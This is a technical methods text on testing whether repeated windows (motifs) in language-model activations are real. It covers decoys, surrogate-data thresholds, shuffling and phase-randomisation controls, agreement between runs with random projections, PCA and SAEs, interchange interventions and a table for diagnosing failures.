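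A test for invented motifs can use a decoy that keeps the principal components of a copied window but takes the low-variance part, which PCA discards, from an unrelated window. The decoy's squared distance from the original window is about 0.5T², so the pair is not a motif, but after PCA the distance is zero. Both parts of the decoy come from real activations, whereas pushing a window a long way along one low-variance direction would create vectors unlike any that the model produces.

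A third kind of difference comes from adding a multiple of one SAE feature's decoder direction to every token's activation. A TopK SAE may drop another feature to make room for the new one. The codes then move apart more than the activations do, and the search can lose the motif. The feature should have almost no overlap with the first principal component, because Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 features in each SAE that together reconstruct that component.

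The same planted pairs also test random projection. Every token moves in the same direction, so the difference has an effective rank of 1, which is the worst case for random projection. For comparison, the researcher can plant a second set of pairs whose difference is equally large but points in a new random direction at each token. If the search finds the second set much more often, k is too small for motifs with a constant offset.

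### Motifs in random data

Every search returns a closest pair, so finding one is not evidence of repetition. Castro and Azevedo (2012), in *Significant Motifs in Time Series*, define a motif as any SAX word that occurs more than once. In their example, a randomly generated dataset of length 65,536 contained 65 motifs, which occurred 2.17 times on average and four times at most.

They propose comparing each word's count with the count expected by chance. Their chance model is a Markov chain, which predicts each symbol from the few before it. For words of eight symbols they use the six preceding symbols, which gives

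expected count = N(first seven symbols) × N(last seven symbols) / (3 × N(middle six symbols))

Here N is the number of times a string occurs within the words. The 3 appears because a string of six symbols can start at three places in a word of eight. If the three counts are 30, 60 and 200, the expected count is 3. A word that occurs ten times then has a p-value of about 0.001, which is the probability of at least ten occurrences by chance.

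Testing many words produces some small p-values by chance, so Castro and Azevedo compare two corrections. Holm's method limits the probability of accepting any false motif to 5%. With 65 motifs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/65, or about 0.0008, so the word in the example would fail. The other correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false motifs among those accepted.

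They tested 52 datasets, including these:

| Dataset | Motifs | p below 0.05 | Holm | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 61 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Another random walk | 754 | 259 | 2 | 5 |
| Brain activity (EEG) | 2,880 | 1,107 | 0 | 0 |

The corrections remove nearly all the motifs in the random walks. But Holm's method accepted two, when it should have at most a 5% chance of accepting any false motif, which suggests that the chance model is partly wrong. This may be because the test treats the occurrences of a word as independent, which Castro and Azevedo say they cannot guarantee.

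The method suits SAX words and strings of SAE features. *Coherent-structure dynamics in wall turbulence from state-space trajectories* (2026) uses simulation for a similar purpose. It generates random sequences in which each pair of adjacent states occurs as often as in the real sequence, then compares how often each longer run of states occurs in the random sequences and the real one.

In *Ranking and significance of variable-length similarity-based time series motifs*, Serrà, Serra and colleagues (2015) compute p-values for searches that rank pairs of windows by distance. They fit a beta distribution to the distances between randomly chosen windows. A pair's p-value is the probability, under this fit, of a distance at least as small as the pair's. They fit each window length separately, because adjusting distances for length does not make them comparable across lengths. After tests on nine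 datasets with eight distance measures, they concluded that it is hard to justify comparing motifs whose lengths differ by more than 40 steps.

These p-values are useful for choosing between window lengths, but less useful for deciding whether a match is real. In one of their examples, the curve was fitted to 2,000 sampled distances per length. The closest of 5×10¹¹ pairs would have a p-value of around 2×10⁻¹² by chance, so the result would depend on the curve's shape far beyond the sampled distances.

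### A threshold from surrogate data

A more direct method is to run the whole search on surrogate datasets and record the closest match in each. This needs no separate correction for the number of comparisons, because each search covers every pair.

For a test at level α, Schreiber and Schmitz generate 1/α − 1 surrogates, which is 19 at the 5% level, and check whether the real data give a more extreme value than all of them. If the closest matches in 19 surrogate searches lie between 0.41T and 0.47T, the threshold is 0.41T. Real data with no more structure than the surrogates would produce a closer match only 5% of the time.

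With B surrogates, the p-value of the closest real match is

p = (1 + number of surrogates with an equally close or closer match) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this formula for testing explanations of neural networks. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real data as one of the datasets, so p can never be zero. With 99 surrogates, the 5% threshold is the fifth-smallest of their closest-match distances. Testing five layers at an overall level of 5% requires testing each at 1%, which takes at least 99 surrogates per layer.

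The surrogates should have the same document lengths as the real data, and the program should use the same k and exclusion zone for both. The number of dimensions can determine whether a pattern is significant. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, patterns in neural activity were significant against surrogates, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle and movement signals. PCA should also be refitted to each surrogate, so that any phantom oscillations can appear there too.

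For a million tokens at k = 64, 19 surrogate searches take about 17 hours on a core doing 10¹⁰ multiplications a second. At full width they would take 45 days.

### Choosing the surrogates

The simplest surrogate shuffles the activation vectors within each document. This keeps every vector, and hence the covariance, the massive activations and the SAE codes, but destroys the order of the vectors. *Motifs in temporal hypergraphs* (2026), which studies recurring patterns of group interactions, warns that shuffling times across a whole dataset can make motifs artificially rare, so it shuffles only within coarse time windows. Shuffling activations within blocks of 128 tokens would roughly preserve their subject matter and position in the document.

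Shuffling also removes smoothness, so smooth activations can score higher than this surrogate even if they contain no motif. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* describes the same problem for recorded neurons. Shuffling across time keeps the dimensionality of the data but not the smoothness, and shuffling across task conditions does the reverse.

A random walk can match both if it is pulled back towards an average, like the one that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed:

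x(t) = μ + ρ(x(t − 1) − μ) + √(1 − ρ²) e(t)

where μ is the mean activation vector, ρ is the measured correlation between successive vectors, and e(t) is a random normal vector with the same covariance as the activations. This walk is equally smooth in every direction, whereas real activations may drift slowly in some and change quickly in others. (*Wasserstein recurrence networks for multiscale time series pattern analysis* (2026) uses an ordinary random walk, Brownian motion, to set distance thresholds for recurring patterns.)

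Phase randomisation produces control data that are as smooth as the real activations in each direction. The program takes the Fourier transform of each coordinate over the tokens of a document, shifts the phase of each frequency by a random amount, and transforms back. Schreiber and Schmitz explain that using the same phase shifts for every coordinate also preserves the correlations between coordinates. The method treats the end of a document as if it joined the beginning, so a difference between the activations at the two ends adds spurious rapid variation, mainly in smooth components. Choosing a stretch of the document whose ends nearly match reduces this effect.

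In language models, phase randomisation spreads a massive activation at one token over the whole document, so the researcher should remove massive activations first. It also preserves loops, so if a model repeats a six-token phrase throughout a document, the surrogate also repeats every six tokens and the real loop won't appear significant.

Tensor maximum entropy is an alternative for texts of equal length. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes the method, which generates data that match, on average, the real means and the covariances across times, dimensions and stimuli, but are otherwise as random as possible. For activations, texts would replace stimuli and positions in the text would replace times. Because the method includes covariances between positions, it can reproduce effects that depend on position.

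For a different kind of comparison, the researcher gives the same texts to a copy of the model with random weights and expresses distances as fractions of that copy's own T. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that random networks may preserve or even amplify sparse structure in their inputs. Repeated wording will therefore probably produce close matches in both the trained and untrained networks. To find other kinds of repetition, the program should exclude pairs with many identical tokens from both searches. Otherwise, the threshold will be close to zero.

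*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that comparison with fully reinitialised networks rules out explanations that random computation could produce equally well. This comparison can't rule out the effects of massive activations, because they arise during training, so matches between first tokens could easily pass the test.

| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled within blocks | Every vector, SAE codes, rough position | Token order, smoothness |
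| Random walk | Mean, covariance, average smoothness | Massive activations, motifs, loops |
| Phase-randomised | Mean, covariance, smoothness in each direction, loops | Massive activations, other motifs |
| Untrained network | Text, token positions, architecture | Everything learned in training, including massive activations |

### Agreement between runs

Repeating the search with new random matrices, PCA samples or SAE seeds shows which matches depend on a particular choice. Two runs agree on a match if they return nearly the same token positions for both windows. If each of s runs finds a given pair independently with probability p, the probability that at least r runs find it is

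P = Σⱼ C(s, j) pʲ(1 − p)ˢ⁻ʲ

where j runs from r to s and C(s, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs from s. For five runs, with p = 0.9 for a true match and 0.01 for a false one, this gives:

| Runs required | Probability of keeping a true match | Probability of keeping a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.99999 | 0.049 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.9995 | 0.00098 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 9.9×10⁻⁶ |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 5×10⁻⁸ |
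| 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Runs that each use a new Gaussian matrix are exactly independent, because the texts stay the same and each matrix is drawn separately. However, p varies from pair to pair. A pair just outside the threshold may pass about half the time, and it then has about a one-half chance of passing at least three of five runs.

PCA fitted to different samples tends to find similar leading components, so it repeats the same errors. SAEs trained with different seeds vary more, but they still share a model and training data. If all five runs give the same result for one pair in ten and are independent for the rest, a false match passes three of five runs with a probability of about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, a hundred times the figure in the table.

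How many features SAEs share from run to run also depends on how they were trained. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the code's entries, and 94.9% of the 50 most important features then recurred in another run, up from 6.4% without the penalty. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Such SAEs could share more features and still lose as many motifs.

For random projections, requiring agreement between runs is usually less effective than increasing k. With the same unrelated pairs and constant offsets as in the earlier calculation of chance matches, requiring two runs at k = 32 to return the same pair leaves about 12 expected chance matches among a million tokens and misses 4.4% of motifs at 0.4T. Averaging the squared distances from the two runs is equivalent to a single projection with k = 64, which gives 66 chance matches but misses only 0.3% of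 the motifs. Checking 66 candidates in the full space takes almost no time, but it cannot recover a motif that the search missed.

### Checking the effect on the output

Two windows can pass all these tests and still play different roles in the model. A small difference between their activations may lie in a direction that strongly affects later layers. Even if their activation vectors are identical at one layer, later layers also attend to the preceding text, which may differ.

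To test whether matched windows are interchangeable, the researcher can swap one for the other (an interchange intervention) and measure how much the predictions for the following tokens change. Swapping in unrelated windows shows how large a change to expect without a match. As a second comparison, the researcher can move the original vectors by the same distances as the matched swap, but in random directions. If the matched window changes the predictions more than the random displacements do, the remaining difference between the matched windows probably contains information that the model uses.

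The swap will also have no effect if the model ignores both windows. The researcher should therefore alter both windows in the same way, for example by adding the same vector to each, and compare the resulting changes in the log-probabilities of every possible next token. The controls should be unmatched pairs of windows that have similar positions to the matched pair and share as many tokens. If the changes are more alike for the matched pair than for any of 99 control pairs, the p-value is 0.01.

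Turning off an SAE feature in both windows is a less reliable test. Delisle and Tan split the effect of removing important features into a part along the first principal component and a remainder. In four models, removing only the remainder caused 88% to 100% of the damage to predictions, which suggests the removal upset a balance between features that normally cancel. If so, similar damage in two windows would be poor evidence that both use the feature for the same purpose.

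If the two windows respond alike and the swap changes little, they are interchangeable for the outputs measured. The model may still compute those outputs by a different algorithm in each window.

### Diagnosing failures

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Different random matrices return different matches | k is too small, or the differences have a low effective rank | Compute the effective rank and double k |
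| PCA returns the same false match in every run | The windows differ in the discarded directions | Compute the full distance and store the discarded length |
| The search loses planted motifs after whitening or rescaling | Reduced distances exceed the true ones | Remove the scaling or raise the filter's threshold |
| SAE codes are far apart but reconstructions are close | The SAE switches between similar features | Repeat with a second SAE and compare token positions |
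| Most matches involve first tokens or punctuation | Massive activations | Measure the first component's share of variance and remove the affected tokens |
| An untrained network gives equally close matches | Repeated wording | Count identical aligned tokens |
| Matches beat shuffled data but not random walks | Smoothness or slow drift | Widen the exclusion zone and test windows with their averages subtracted |
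| Precision is high in the sample but low in the full collection | The number of unrelated pairs has grown faster than the number of motifs | Set the threshold again with surrogates of full length |
| Close windows change the output when swapped | The difference lies in a direction that the model uses | Swap one component of the difference at a time |
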